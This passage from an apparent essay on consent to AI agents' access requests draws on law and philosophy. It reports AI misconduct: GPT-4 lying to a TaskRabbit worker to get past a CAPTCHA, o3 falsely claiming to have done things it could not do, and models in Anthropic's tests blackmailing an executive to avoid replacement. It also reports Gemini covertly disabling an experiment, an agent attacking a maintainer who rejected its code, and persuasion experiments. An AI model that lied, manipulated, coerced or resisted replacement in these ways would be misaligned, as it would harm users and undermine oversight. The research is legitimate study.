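How much a visitor's lie matters depends partly on the place he enters. Kerr argues in *Norms of Computer Trespass* that trespass law works because people share a sense of which places are private. Courts have found trespass in even slight intrusions into a home, including entry on false pretences, but a shop is open to more or less anyone. People do not yet share such expectations about computers, so Kerr thinks judges should choose the rule that works best. He proposes treating public websites as open to everyone and anything behind a password as private. He thinks access with a shared password should be lawful unless the person using it deliberately goes beyond what the account holder wanted done.

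A mailbox is clearly on the private side of that line. A provider that gains access to one by promising to chase invoices, then searches it for sales leads, is much more like the false meter reader than the restaurant critic. The owner wants the invoices chased and doesn't otherwise want the provider in the mailbox.

Mund (2018), in *Protecting Deceptive Academic Research Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, relies on *Desnick* to reach a more permissive conclusion. He discusses researchers who want to create false profiles on housing and job websites to find out whether the sites' software discriminates. He thinks they can do so freely on a site where anyone can register. He would sometimes also let them use false profiles to get past a real check, because courts have long accepted undercover work by police and by people who test landlords for racial bias. That argument depends on the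 public value of the research, so it doesn't excuse a company that lies to get business. But the law may one day have to decide whether an AI agent that poses as a customer to expose a fraud should get the same leeway.

### The deal-breaker view

Philosophers have argued about the same question mostly using examples about sex, where people often lie and the stakes of invalid consent are high. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, attacks the "lenient thesis", that it is only a minor wrong to deceive someone into sex by lying about trivial things such as one's job or natural hair colour. He argues that a lie invalidates consent if it is about a deal-breaker, meaning any feature of the encounter that would make the person, all things considered, unwilling to go ahead. A man who starts a conversation by pretending to admire a stranger's umbrella doesn't invalidate her later consent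 to sex if, by then, she wouldn't care what he thinks of it.

Dougherty argues that when we give permission, we give up only the rights we intend to give up. In his example, someone lets a friend dye her hair chestnut brown, and the friend secretly uses pink. She permitted only brown dye, so she didn't permit what happened. The same reasoning seems to apply to any fact a person has made a condition of her consent, however odd. If we count only some of her conditions, we substitute our own view of what should matter to her. That is awkward for any theory on which consent is meant to protect her authority over her own life.

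Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, replies that this argument can't be confined to sex and becomes troubling when applied more widely, since small deceptions make social life run more smoothly. A guest who gets a second invitation only by falsely praising the host's terrible paintings seems, on Dougherty's view, to be in the house without valid consent. Jubb thinks that deceptions differ in seriousness and needn't seriously undermine consent. Dougherty can agree that they differ in seriousness, because he holds that the seriousness of the wrong depends on how important the right is, and rights over our sex lives are far more important than rights over our lawns. So the flattering guest may lack consent and yet have done very little wrong, though this implies that minor trespassing of this kind is common.

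Some critics return to the legal distinction between deception about the nature of an interaction and deception about surrounding facts. According to *Sexual Deception* (2023), a conference abstract, Green argued in 2020 that only the first invalidates consent, though the second may be a separate wrong. In *Not What I Agreed To* (2021), Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa draw a similar distinction for different reasons. When a man secretly removes a condom, they think his partner did give valid consent, but to a different act. Which act people agreed to depends on the shared meaning of what they said, so a white lie doesn't change the agreement. For an AI agent, this means asking what "access to the mailbox to chase invoices" ordinarily covers. It doesn't cover selling copies of the mail, and a lie about how many other firms use the product wouldn't change what it covers.

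Some of Dougherty's critics share his conclusion about lies but reject his explanation. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) point out that if deal-breakers limit what a person permits, they do so even when nobody has lied. They use one of Dougherty's cases, in which Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty has to say that Courtney hasn't validly consented. He adds that Candace is blameless, since she took all reasonable measures to check.

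Bromwich and Millum answer that for many decisions this excuse will not be available, because people have to check when there is a real chance that consent is invalid. A doctor must find out whether a patient who is confused after a blow to the head can still make decisions, even if that delays treatment for hours. Two people after a good first date can be fairly sure that some fact about one of them would put the other off, such as a vote in the last election or a remark made at school. If an undiscovered deal-breaker makes sex nonconsensual, they would need at least an hour of questions before going to bed. Bromwich and Millum think the view also confuses consent with the absence of regret, because people often discover that an experience felt different from what they expected and wish they had refused. Their own explanation, which they also give for concealed risks in drug trials, is that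 consent fails because the liar controls the other person's decision.

For a company asking for access, this last account seems better than Dougherty's. A provider with a million users can be certain that some of them would refuse if they knew where its offices are or who sits on its board. It would be absurd to conclude that the provider is trespassing in those users' mailboxes when it doesn't know which users they are. But if the accountant asks whether the provider sells advertising, and the AI agent says no because the truth would lose the sale, it shouldn't matter whether other people would think the question important, because she does and the provider knew it. Jubb's worry about social life also has little force here, since nobody needs a software company to tell white lies and it can always decline to answer.

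### Two machines that asked for help

Researchers studied machines that asked for access under false pretences well before today's AI agents. In 2017 Booth and colleagues placed a small, remotely controlled robot outside a key-card-only student residence at Harvard, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Without a disguise, 3 of 16 individuals and 10 of 14 groups did so. When the researchers disguised it as a delivery robot for a made-up food company, 16 of 21 individuals let it in. Of the 8 people who had wondered whether it was carrying a bomb, 7 let it in anyway.

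The numbers are small, but the false story seems to have made a large difference. It made the robot legally similar to the false meter reader, who gets into private space by claiming to have a job to do there. The students also had no authority to admit strangers to a building full of other people's rooms, so even without the false story, the robot would have needed someone else's permission.

The best-known case of an AI system lying to a person comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle websites use to block programs, and a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit was asked to solve it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 said that it was not a robot and that it had a vision impairment. He solved the puzzle and received a five-star review and a 10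 percent tip.

Staff of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was testing the model for OpenAI, set the task, pointed the model towards TaskRabbit, and carried out its steps on the website because it could not browse by itself. When the worker asked his question, they had the model reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The test therefore shows that the model produced the lie itself, for a reason it had written down, but not that it set out alone to hire and trick someone.

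The worker knew that he was solving a puzzle for money, so on the traditional view his agreement was valid. On Dougherty's view, its validity depends on whether working for a robot would have been a deal-breaker, and the worker's question suggests that it might have been. But even if his agreement was valid, he could not consent on behalf of the website's owner, who used the CAPTCHA to keep programs out.

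### Falsehoods that nobody intended

Many false statements by AI systems don't look like lies. OpenAI's model o3, released in 2025, sometimes told users that it had done things it couldn't do, such as running code on a laptop, and 80,000 Hours reports that it sometimes insisted on this when challenged. No one at OpenAI wanted it to make these claims. An AI agent with the same fault could tell the accountant that it had deleted its copies of the client files, and she would leave it connected because she believed it.

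Whether such a falsehood invalidates her permission depends on which legal test applies. Under *Theofel*, a defendant "must have consciously procured consent through improper means", and the magistrate's finding of bad faith was enough to show that Farey-Jones had done so. The opinion seems at first to use a weaker test, taken from a standard textbook on torts, of whether the intruder "ought to have known" about the mistake. The judges added the stricter test in February 2004, when they replaced a footnote to say that the weaker one was not enough for the Stored Communications Act, which also defines a crime.

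An AI agent has no legal state of mind, so the conscious wrongdoing must be that of a person or a company. If the provider's tests show that its AI agent regularly understates what it will open, and the provider ships it anyway because doing so gets more clicks, that comes close to bad faith. The provider is not liable under this statute if nobody noticed the problem, even when its testing was poor.

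Under the "ought to have known" test, a company's poor testing of its AI system would count against it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, a British Columbia tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after his grandmother died, that he could apply for the bereavement discount after buying the ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Because the case was about money, the tribunal did not have to decide whether a careless falsehood would invalidate permission to enter someone's account.

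Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party can cancel a contract because of even an innocent misrepresentation, if it was material and the party was justified in relying on it. The rule covers honest mistakes because cancelling returns both sides to where they were, without punishing anyone, and because it would be unfair for the speaker to keep a bargain that rested on a false statement.

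A provider that sells an AI agent as fit to run someone's mailbox can hardly argue that the user was wrong to believe what the agent said about the mailbox because everybody knows AI systems make mistakes. Posner made a similar argument against Dr Desnick, who had let an ABC crew into his main clinic on a promise of fair coverage. Posner thought a successful businessman should treat the promises of investigative journalists with some scepticism. But journalists don't advertise their promises as a service, as the provider does with its agent.

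Philosophers' answers depend on whether their theories begin with the asker's duties or with what the consenting person must be aware of, a distinction Dougherty draws. On a duty-based account, how she came to be mistaken matters a great deal, and her consent may still be valid if the provider couldn't have prevented the falsehood. On an awareness-based account, her mistake alone can invalidate her consent, and the provider's innocence affects only how much we blame it.

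Both accounts seem right about some falsehoods. If the AI agent said that it would open only invoices, her permission covered only invoices, even if others honestly believed it covered the whole mailbox. If the falsehood concerned a reason for agreeing, it is more plausible that an honest provider may rely on her answer until it learns the truth. After that, it would be relying on a mistake it knows about, so it should stop using the access and tell her.

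### Four lies by the accountant's AI agent

The table applies these tests to four deliberate lies. In the first three, the AI agent asks the accountant for access to the office mailbox. In the fourth, it writes to a client. The entries assume that the AI agent stays within the words of the permission, except in the first row of the *Baugh* column, where it breaks a limit while inside the mailbox. Some entries are guesses about cases no court has decided.

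| The lie | Kozinski's trespass test | Smith's rule in *Baugh* | Dougherty's deal-breaker view | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it will do: it says it will open only invoices, but it copies everything. | Invalid. The mistake is about the access itself. | Entry is permitted, but copying the rest exceeds the permission. | Invalid if she objects to the copying. | Voidable, and perhaps void if she could not have found out. |
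| Why it wants access: it says it needs the mail to chase invoices, but the provider wants sales leads. | Probably invalid, because a mailbox is private. | Valid. She can sue for fraud. | Invalid if she would not help the provider find customers. | Voidable if the purpose was material. |
| Who approved it: it says the firm's owner has agreed, but he has not. | Invalid. This is closest to the false subpoena. | Valid as far as the lie goes, but she may lack authority. | Invalid if she would have refused without his approval. | Voidable, if she had authority to bind the firm at all. |
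| Whether it is human: it signs as "Anna from accounts" and asks a client to share a folder. | Uncertain. It depends on whether a program exposes the files to anyone new. | Valid. The client can sue for fraud. | Invalid if the client won't deal with a program. | Voidable if the client reasonably cared. |

The lie about being human is the hardest to classify. If "Anna" is a program that works inside the firm's own system and reads the same pages a human bookkeeper would have read, the client's files are no more exposed than she expected. If the program sends the pages to an outside provider, the client has given a company she had never heard of access to her files, and the false name has hidden that from her. Even in the first case, she may have had her own reasons for wanting a person, and a client who asks directly whether she is dealing with one should be told the truth.

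The false claim of approval is probably the easiest one to make by accident. Suppose the owner replied "sounds good" to an email about the AI agent's weekly report, and the agent took this as approval to access his mailbox. The owner hasn't agreed to that, whatever the law says about deception. But nobody has consciously done anything wrong, so the *Theofel* footnote would probably protect the provider. The provider would do worse under the "ought to have known" test, because it could have had the agent check a record of the owner's decisions instead of guessing from his mail.

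Providers can prevent some of these falsehoods by not letting the AI system write the important parts of the request. The software that controls the connection already records which folders the AI agent can open and whether it can send mail, so the software can fill in those lines. It could also require the owner to press his own approval button before it adds a statement that he has approved.

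## When do threats, pressure or persuasion invalidate permission?

Permission can be invalid even when the request for it is accurate in every detail. Suppose the accountant's AI agent finds a draft letter showing that she is looking for another job, and threatens to tell her boss unless she connects the office mailbox. She knows exactly what she is agreeing to, but her decision is hardly voluntary. Lawyers and philosophers mostly agree that serious threats like this one invalidate permission. They find it harder to judge hard bargains, nagging and arguments so skilful that few people resist them.

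### Duress and coercion

In American contract law, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* lets a person cancel an agreement for duress if an improper threat induced her to make it and left her no reasonable alternative. Improper threats include threatening a crime and threatening in bad faith to break a contract. Courts consider whether the threat actually induced this person to agree, even if a braver person would have ignored it. They are stricter about alternatives, so someone who could easily have bought elsewhere or gone to court usually can't cancel the agreement.

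New York's highest court applied these ideas to a business threat in *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971). Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy with gear parts from Austin. Austin stopped deliveries until Loral agreed to pay more and place another order. Loral asked the other suppliers on its approved list, but none could deliver in time, so it agreed to Austin's terms. The court let Loral recover the price increases.

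In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who later developed the fair-transaction model with Miller, drew on cases like this to conclude that a proposal coerces someone only if she has no acceptable alternative to agreeing and the other party has no right to make the proposal. A patient who will die without an amputation has no acceptable alternative, but the surgeon does nothing wrong by offering one, so the patient's consent is valid. If a stranger threatens to step on your toe unless you hand over your house keys, the threat is wrongful, but you could put up with a sore toe, so on Wertheimer's account you aren't coerced. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Informed Consent* notes that doctors and ethicists would usually treat a threat of even slight pain as invalidating a patient's consent.

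To apply Wertheimer's account, we need to tell threats from offers. The encyclopedia roughly defines a threat as making someone worse off than she "is or should be" if she refuses, but how well off she is and how well off she should be can differ. In an example from Robert Nozick, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does an extra task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him.

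Wertheimer compares a proposal with what the person is entitled to, which he calls the moral baseline. This gives the right answer in the slave example, but we can't decide whether a proposal is coercive until we know what the parties owe each other. Doctors' duties to their patients are fairly well settled, but AI providers' duties to their users are not.

### Threats, warnings and conditions

The threat to expose the accountant's job search is improper on almost any view, even though telling her boss might be legal and asking for mailbox access is legal. Under the Restatement, a threat to do something legal can still be improper if the act would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the person making the threat, and the resulting bargain is unfair. For the threat to invalidate her permission, she must also lack a reasonable alternative. She could tell her boss about the job search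 herself, which would be awkward. Doing so would be much worse if the secret were an illness she had kept private.

A provider can hardly call its own AI agent a third party and disown the agent's threats, even though the agent is not a party to any contract. Under the Restatement, a victim can cancel even if a third party made the threat, unless the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the threat, and gave something of value or relied on the deal. Even if the agent counted as a third party, the provider would have to stop using the access once it learned how the agent got it.

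Suppose instead the AI agent tells her that the reminders won't go out before the quarter closes unless it gets access to the mailbox. If that is true, it is only a warning. She may feel a lot of pressure, but it comes from the deadline, and refusing leaves her where she would have been if the agent had never asked. The answer changes if the agent knew on Monday that it needed the mailbox and waited until Friday afternoon to say so. By then she no longer has time to send the reminders herself, and a provider that times its requests for when refusing would hurt her most has taken that option away from her.

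A service that refuses to work at all without access to the full mailbox usually isn't making a threat either. The firm has no right to the service on terms the firm chooses, and the accountant can follow up on the invoices by hand or try a competitor. But if the firm has paid for a year and moved its books onto the service, and the provider then demands access to the mailbox in the last week of the quarter, the case looks much more like *Austin*.

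Sometimes a service is the only option. Miller and Wertheimer argue that consent fails only when the proposal itself unfairly takes options away. Some writers think that having no decent choice is enough to make consent involuntary, as in the encyclopedia's example of a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. But a rich patient whose only hope is a very unpleasant drug has no decent choice either, and nobody thinks her doctor should withhold it. Even if the poor man's consent is valid, he would choose more freely if the researchers gave him the drug whether or not he joined. Similarly, a provider can let people upload a list of unpaid invoices if they don't want to connect a mailbox. When others do connect one, the provider has better evidence that they wanted to.

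People can also feel threatened when nobody has threatened them. A patient whose own doctor invites him to join a study may worry that his care will suffer if he declines. Doctors and ethicists usually treat his consent as invalid if the fear is well founded or the doctor encouraged it, and often even if she didn't. Someone who relies on an AI agent every day could reasonably wonder whether it will work less well if they refuse a request. The provider can settle this with a sentence beside the "Deny" button saying what will and won't change.

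### "Freely given" consent in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter than duress law about take-it-or-leave-it requests. It requires consent to the use of personal data to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". *can agentic AI consent on your behalf?*, by the data-protection blogger ava, applies this definition to AI agents. Pressure and manipulation prevent consent from being freely given, and imbalances of power count against it. According to ava, people must also be able to accept some uses of their data and refuse others, instead of having to accept them together, which is called bundling. Under Article 7(4), courts and regulators must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes a service conditional on data use that the service doesn't need.

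Suppose a freelancer connects her own mailbox to an AI agent so that it can chase her unpaid invoices. (An office mailbox is harder because under the GDPR each person consents only for their own data.) The provider may not need her consent to read the invoices, since the GDPR separately allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract with her. If it wants to train AI models on her emails and relies on her consent for that, it has to ask separately. If it refuses to chase invoices unless she agrees to the training, her consent probably isn't freely given, even though she could easily have used another provider and no court would call it duress.

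In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that Facebook's dominant position does not by itself invalidate its users' consent, but is an important factor in deciding whether they gave it freely. Users must be able to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need without giving up the service altogether. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without those data uses.

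The GDPR changes the baseline in Wertheimer's test by treating people as entitled to refuse unneeded data uses and still get the service. Withholding the service from those who refuse therefore looks more like a threat than an ordinary condition of sale. A provider could try to avoid this rule by designing a product that needs all of a person's data, such as an AI agent that can't find invoices without searching all of someone's mail. But the court held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable and there is no workable, less intrusive alternative. The provider's claim to need the whole mailbox is weak if competitors' agents can find invoices by searching only one folder.

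### AI models that used blackmail

The threat to expose the accountant resembles threats that AI models made in experiments Anthropic published in 2025. Each model controlled a fictional company's email and learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent. If the executive had given in, he would have permitted the model to keep using the company's computers, but under pressure that a court would recognise as duress.

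The conditions were highly artificial, because the researchers put news of the affair and the planned replacement in the same inbox and deliberately left the models few other ways out. Anthropic tested 16 models and found that models from every developer sometimes turned to blackmail or similar acts "when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals", as quoted in a summary by the software developer Simon Willison. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in under 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. These results show that the models could form and carry out a coercive plan without anyone telling them to, but the rates don't measure how often an ordinary user will encounter one.

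Anthropic's later models do much better on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools such as email. In a dramatic office story, the model seems to have defaulted to acting like the AI characters in the texts it had learned from, including science fiction.

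In one set of experiments, a model misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over three tests that included blackmail. Training it on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI system behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations about users' own ethical dilemmas worked equally well and seemed to carry over better to other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and the model almost never used blackmail in that test. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A score near zero on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't threaten people in some other way.

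Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other failures in newer models from six developers. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and made covert changes to disable it in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models made none in 200. An AI agent that secretly changes an experiment isn't coercing anyone, because it never asks for permission. In another simulation, models coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers adjusted their scenarios to find failures, so these rates don't describe normal use either.

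Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The attack put pressure on someone who controls access, but a maintainer with some support can reasonably put up with a hostile blog post. So by Wertheimer's account, the agent did wrong, but it probably would not have coerced him if he had given in.

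### Between coercion and argument

Faden and Beauchamp, in their 1986 book on informed consent, rank influences by how much they control a person. Coercion, a threat so severe that she can't resist it, always controls her. Rational persuasion, in which she accepts a view because of the reasons someone gives her, never controls her. Most influences between these two are manipulation, which can involve changing her options, information or state of mind. Manipulation defeats consent only if she could not easily have resisted it.

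Wertheimer asks whether the other party had a right to make the proposal, while Faden and Beauchamp ask how it affected the person. Faden and Beauchamp's approach works better for people who are unusually easy to frighten, but it makes it hard for a provider to know in advance which users its requests will control.

Philosophers explain what is wrong with manipulation in three main ways:

- Bypassing reason: the influence works without engaging the person's judgment. An example is putting "Allow" exactly where her thumb was about to land.
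- Trickery: the influence leads her into some kind of mistake, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. A fake countdown clock does this.
- Pressure: the influence makes refusing unpleasant, though not unbearable. An AI agent might ask again every ten minutes after she has said no.

None of these accounts covers every case. A guilt trip gives someone something to think about, so it doesn't simply bypass reason. Nagging doesn't involve a mistake, and placing a button under a user's thumb doesn't put pressure on her.

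Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, combine the first two accounts. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. For them, rational persuasion requires true statements, openness about the persuader's goals, and room for the listener to reflect. They distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome, and note that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. For consent, the process matters more. If an AI agent wears the accountant down until she connects the mailbox, her permission may be defective even if the mail comes to no harm.

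Very mild manipulation does not seem to invalidate consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who puts the hopeful news at the beginning and end of a grim prognosis. A provider that lists the benefits of its AI agent before the risks is doing something similar, and an ordinary reader can take the order into account.

### How persuasive AI systems are

This matters more because AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people's views by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Tailoring messages to each person added less than one point, though many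 researchers had expected AI systems to persuade this way.

Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found 81 percent accurate, but the most persuasive setups were less accurate. Telling GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

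*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and people were in 18,978 conversations. The toughest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI system and seen what it would have said in their place, it still moved views by about 4 points more than they did.

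That lead depended on the length and speed of the AI system's replies. It replied with about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners' sense that a speaker had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the speaker's claims were false.

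Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From opinions to access

Changing someone's opinion about housing policy is very different from getting access to her email, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference matters. In two experiments with 14,779 people, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions. Signing gave away a small amount of access, because people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

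The researchers found no correlation between how much a setup changed opinions and how many signatures it got. Supplying facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions. It also got people to sign, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for doing so. So the opinion studies are a poor guide to which requests for access will succeed, and the finding about volume may not carry over.

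The effect on signing occurred mainly among people who already supported the cause. A user who has just asked an AI agent to chase her invoices is in a similar position, because she already wants the result and only has to agree to one more step.

Persuasion can also get people to give money. In one of the 2026 experiments, 18 professional canvassers supplied by the fundraising firm AppcoUK got people to donate about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had a neutral conversation. An AI system raised donations by about 21 pence.

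Shopping is closer still to what AI agents do. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent chose one. When an AI system tried to persuade them to choose a sponsored book, 61.2 percent did. Telling people about the promotion and labelling the books "Sponsored" lowered this only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Without the warning, fewer than one in four people noticed any steering.

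*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 502 people. More than 90 percent of those who talked to chatbots designed to collect personal details gave some, compared with 24 percent of those who saw a form. One person felt "interrogated" by a blunt chatbot. The researchers confirmed that 40 people gave false details, and 33 of them had talked to one of the two less sympathetic versions. A sympathetic version collected less information than the blunt ones, but people gave it fewer false details and trusted it as much as a harmless chatbot.

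None of these studies measured what people do when an AI agent asks for access to a mailbox, a payment card or a server. Nearly all the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation, and what they gave up was worth little. People may well be more careful with an employer's accounts. But someone who uses an AI agent every day has more reason to trust it than a survey participant has to trust a stranger's chatbot. The fading of opinions is also less reassuring when someone has granted access to their mail. Their enthusiasm may be gone within months, but the provider can copy the mail in the first minute, and the connection stays open until somebody closes it.

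### True statements from a better persuader

Suppose a provider tells its AI agent to get more people to connect their whole mailbox. Over ten minutes, the agent tells the accountant how long she spent on reminders last quarter, which clients paid late, and how well the provider encrypts its files. Every statement is true, and nobody threatens her. She connects her mailbox, although she would have refused if simply asked.

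It is natural to think her permission is valid. The reminders really did take that long, and this was a reason to connect the mailbox before the AI agent mentioned it. If a colleague had said the same things over lunch, nobody would question her decision. Patients consent every day on the advice of surgeons who know far more than they do and may be very persuasive. If a large gap in skill were enough to invalidate consent, an adviser would do better to argue badly. The shopping experiment gives this side a little support. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who kept their book rather than take a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. (Most had preferred the dollar from the start.)

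A speaker can control a decision by choosing which truths someone hears. Bromwich and Millum's researcher did this by leaving out one risk of a drug. An AI system has much more of this power if it picks a few dozen statements from everything it knows and watches how the person reacts to each one. One test for control is whether the AI system could have persuaded the person to refuse with equally true statements. If it could, the person's answer depends on what the provider wanted at least as much as on the facts.

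The experiments suggest that AI systems can often argue successfully for either side. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to argue for one side of a choice, such as a safe fund or a risky one in the financial studies. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or make things up, which is close to the accountant's case. A second group talked to a model told to use manipulative tactics, and a third read one-sided information cards.

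In the financial studies, both versions of the model persuaded more people than the cards did to change sides or to stake bonus money on their plan. The two versions did not differ significantly on those measures. On public policy, the model told to manipulate used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 percent of its replies, against 8.8 percent for the other, but was again not significantly more effective. In the health studies, however, the less manipulative version did no better than the cards and did worse on one measure. An AI system can therefore steer some decisions without much recognisable manipulation, so checking its messages for appeals to guilt won't detect all of its influence.

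The accountant has less protection from persuasion than a jury does. A jury hears lawyers for both sides and then has time to deliberate, so we don't say that lawyers control juries, even though good ones can argue either side. The accountant hears only one side, from an AI agent that can write a page before she has finished reading its last sentence. She may also trust the agent as her own assistant, although in this conversation it is working for the provider. Lawyers call the abuse of a trusting relationship undue influence, which doesn't require a false statement.

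The gap in skill alone doesn't seem enough to invalidate her permission. The problem is that the provider uses the gap to get a particular answer while hiding its goal and leaving out the reasons to refuse. If the AI agent had told her that the provider wanted the whole mailbox, given her the best reasons to refuse and let her decide the next day, its skill would have made her permission stronger, because she would have understood the choice better than she would from a plain prompt. If the agent left out something she would have wanted to know, such as the option of connecting only one folder, her permission would be defective no matter who had asked for it.

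The hardest case is when the AI agent mentions everything but buries the drawbacks among thirty reasons to agree. A fair-transaction theorist could accept her "yes" for a single folder of invoices, where she risks little. It is doubtful that the theorist could accept it for the whole mailbox, because the provider gave her all the facts but arranged them so that she probably wouldn't weigh them properly. Telling her that the AI agent is trying to persuade her may not fix this, given how little the "Sponsored" labels helped.

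A provider can write one short request for access in advance and show everyone the same text, since it doesn't need to persuade anyone as a political campaign or a charity does. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, so a fixed request should leave people freer to decide. The AI agent can still answer questions about the request, including about good reasons to refuse, as long as the provider hasn't instructed or trained it to get a "yes".

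## Who is competent to grant access?

Even when a request is honest and made without pressure, consent is valid only if the person is able to decide about it. The accountant is still able to decide when she clicks "Allow" without reading, because not paying attention is different from being unable to decide. But AI agents also ask for permission from children, people with dementia and people in the middle of a psychotic episode. A provider that accepts everyone's permission will take advantage of some people who can't protect themselves, while one that is too strict will stop others from running their own affairs.

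### Four abilities

Doctors usually judge capacity by four abilities, following the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes them:

- understanding: the person grasps the basic facts;
- appreciation: she believes that the facts apply to her;
- reasoning: she can compare the options and their consequences;
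- choice: she can tell others what she has decided.

Someone can understand the facts without appreciating them. In one of the entry's examples, surgeons want to amputate an elderly woman's gangrenous feet. She can repeat their warning that she may die otherwise, but she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. A Christian Scientist who trusts prayer over her doctor is different, because she hasn't lost touch with reality.

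Doctors assess capacity for each specific decision, and a diagnosis alone doesn't show whether someone has it. The same person may manage a simple choice but not a complicated one, or decide well in the morning but badly after taking medication.

English law is similar. *Incapacity* (McKendrick, 2022), a chapter of a contract law textbook, explains that courts must presume that a person has capacity and can't infer incapacity from an unwise decision. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can't make a decision if she is unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. She counts as understanding the information if she can follow an explanation suited to her, perhaps in simple language or with pictures. Remembering it for only a short time can be enough. So a user's confusion about a permission prompt written for programmers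 is very weak evidence that she lacks capacity.

### The MacArthur study

*The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995) tested these abilities in 249 American hospital patients with schizophrenia, depression or heart disease, and in 249 healthy people of similar age and background. Researchers measured understanding by presenting five paragraphs about an illness and its treatments and asking people to explain them in their own words. They measured reasoning by asking people to choose a treatment for an imaginary patient and give their reasons. The patients also said whether they thought they were ill and whether treatment might help.

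Fifty-two percent of the patients with schizophrenia did badly on at least one measure, compared with 24 percent of those with depression, 12 percent of those with heart disease and 4 percent of the healthy people. But about three-quarters of those with schizophrenia did adequately on any single measure. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which analyses the same groups, found that different measures picked out different patients, so one quick test would miss many people.

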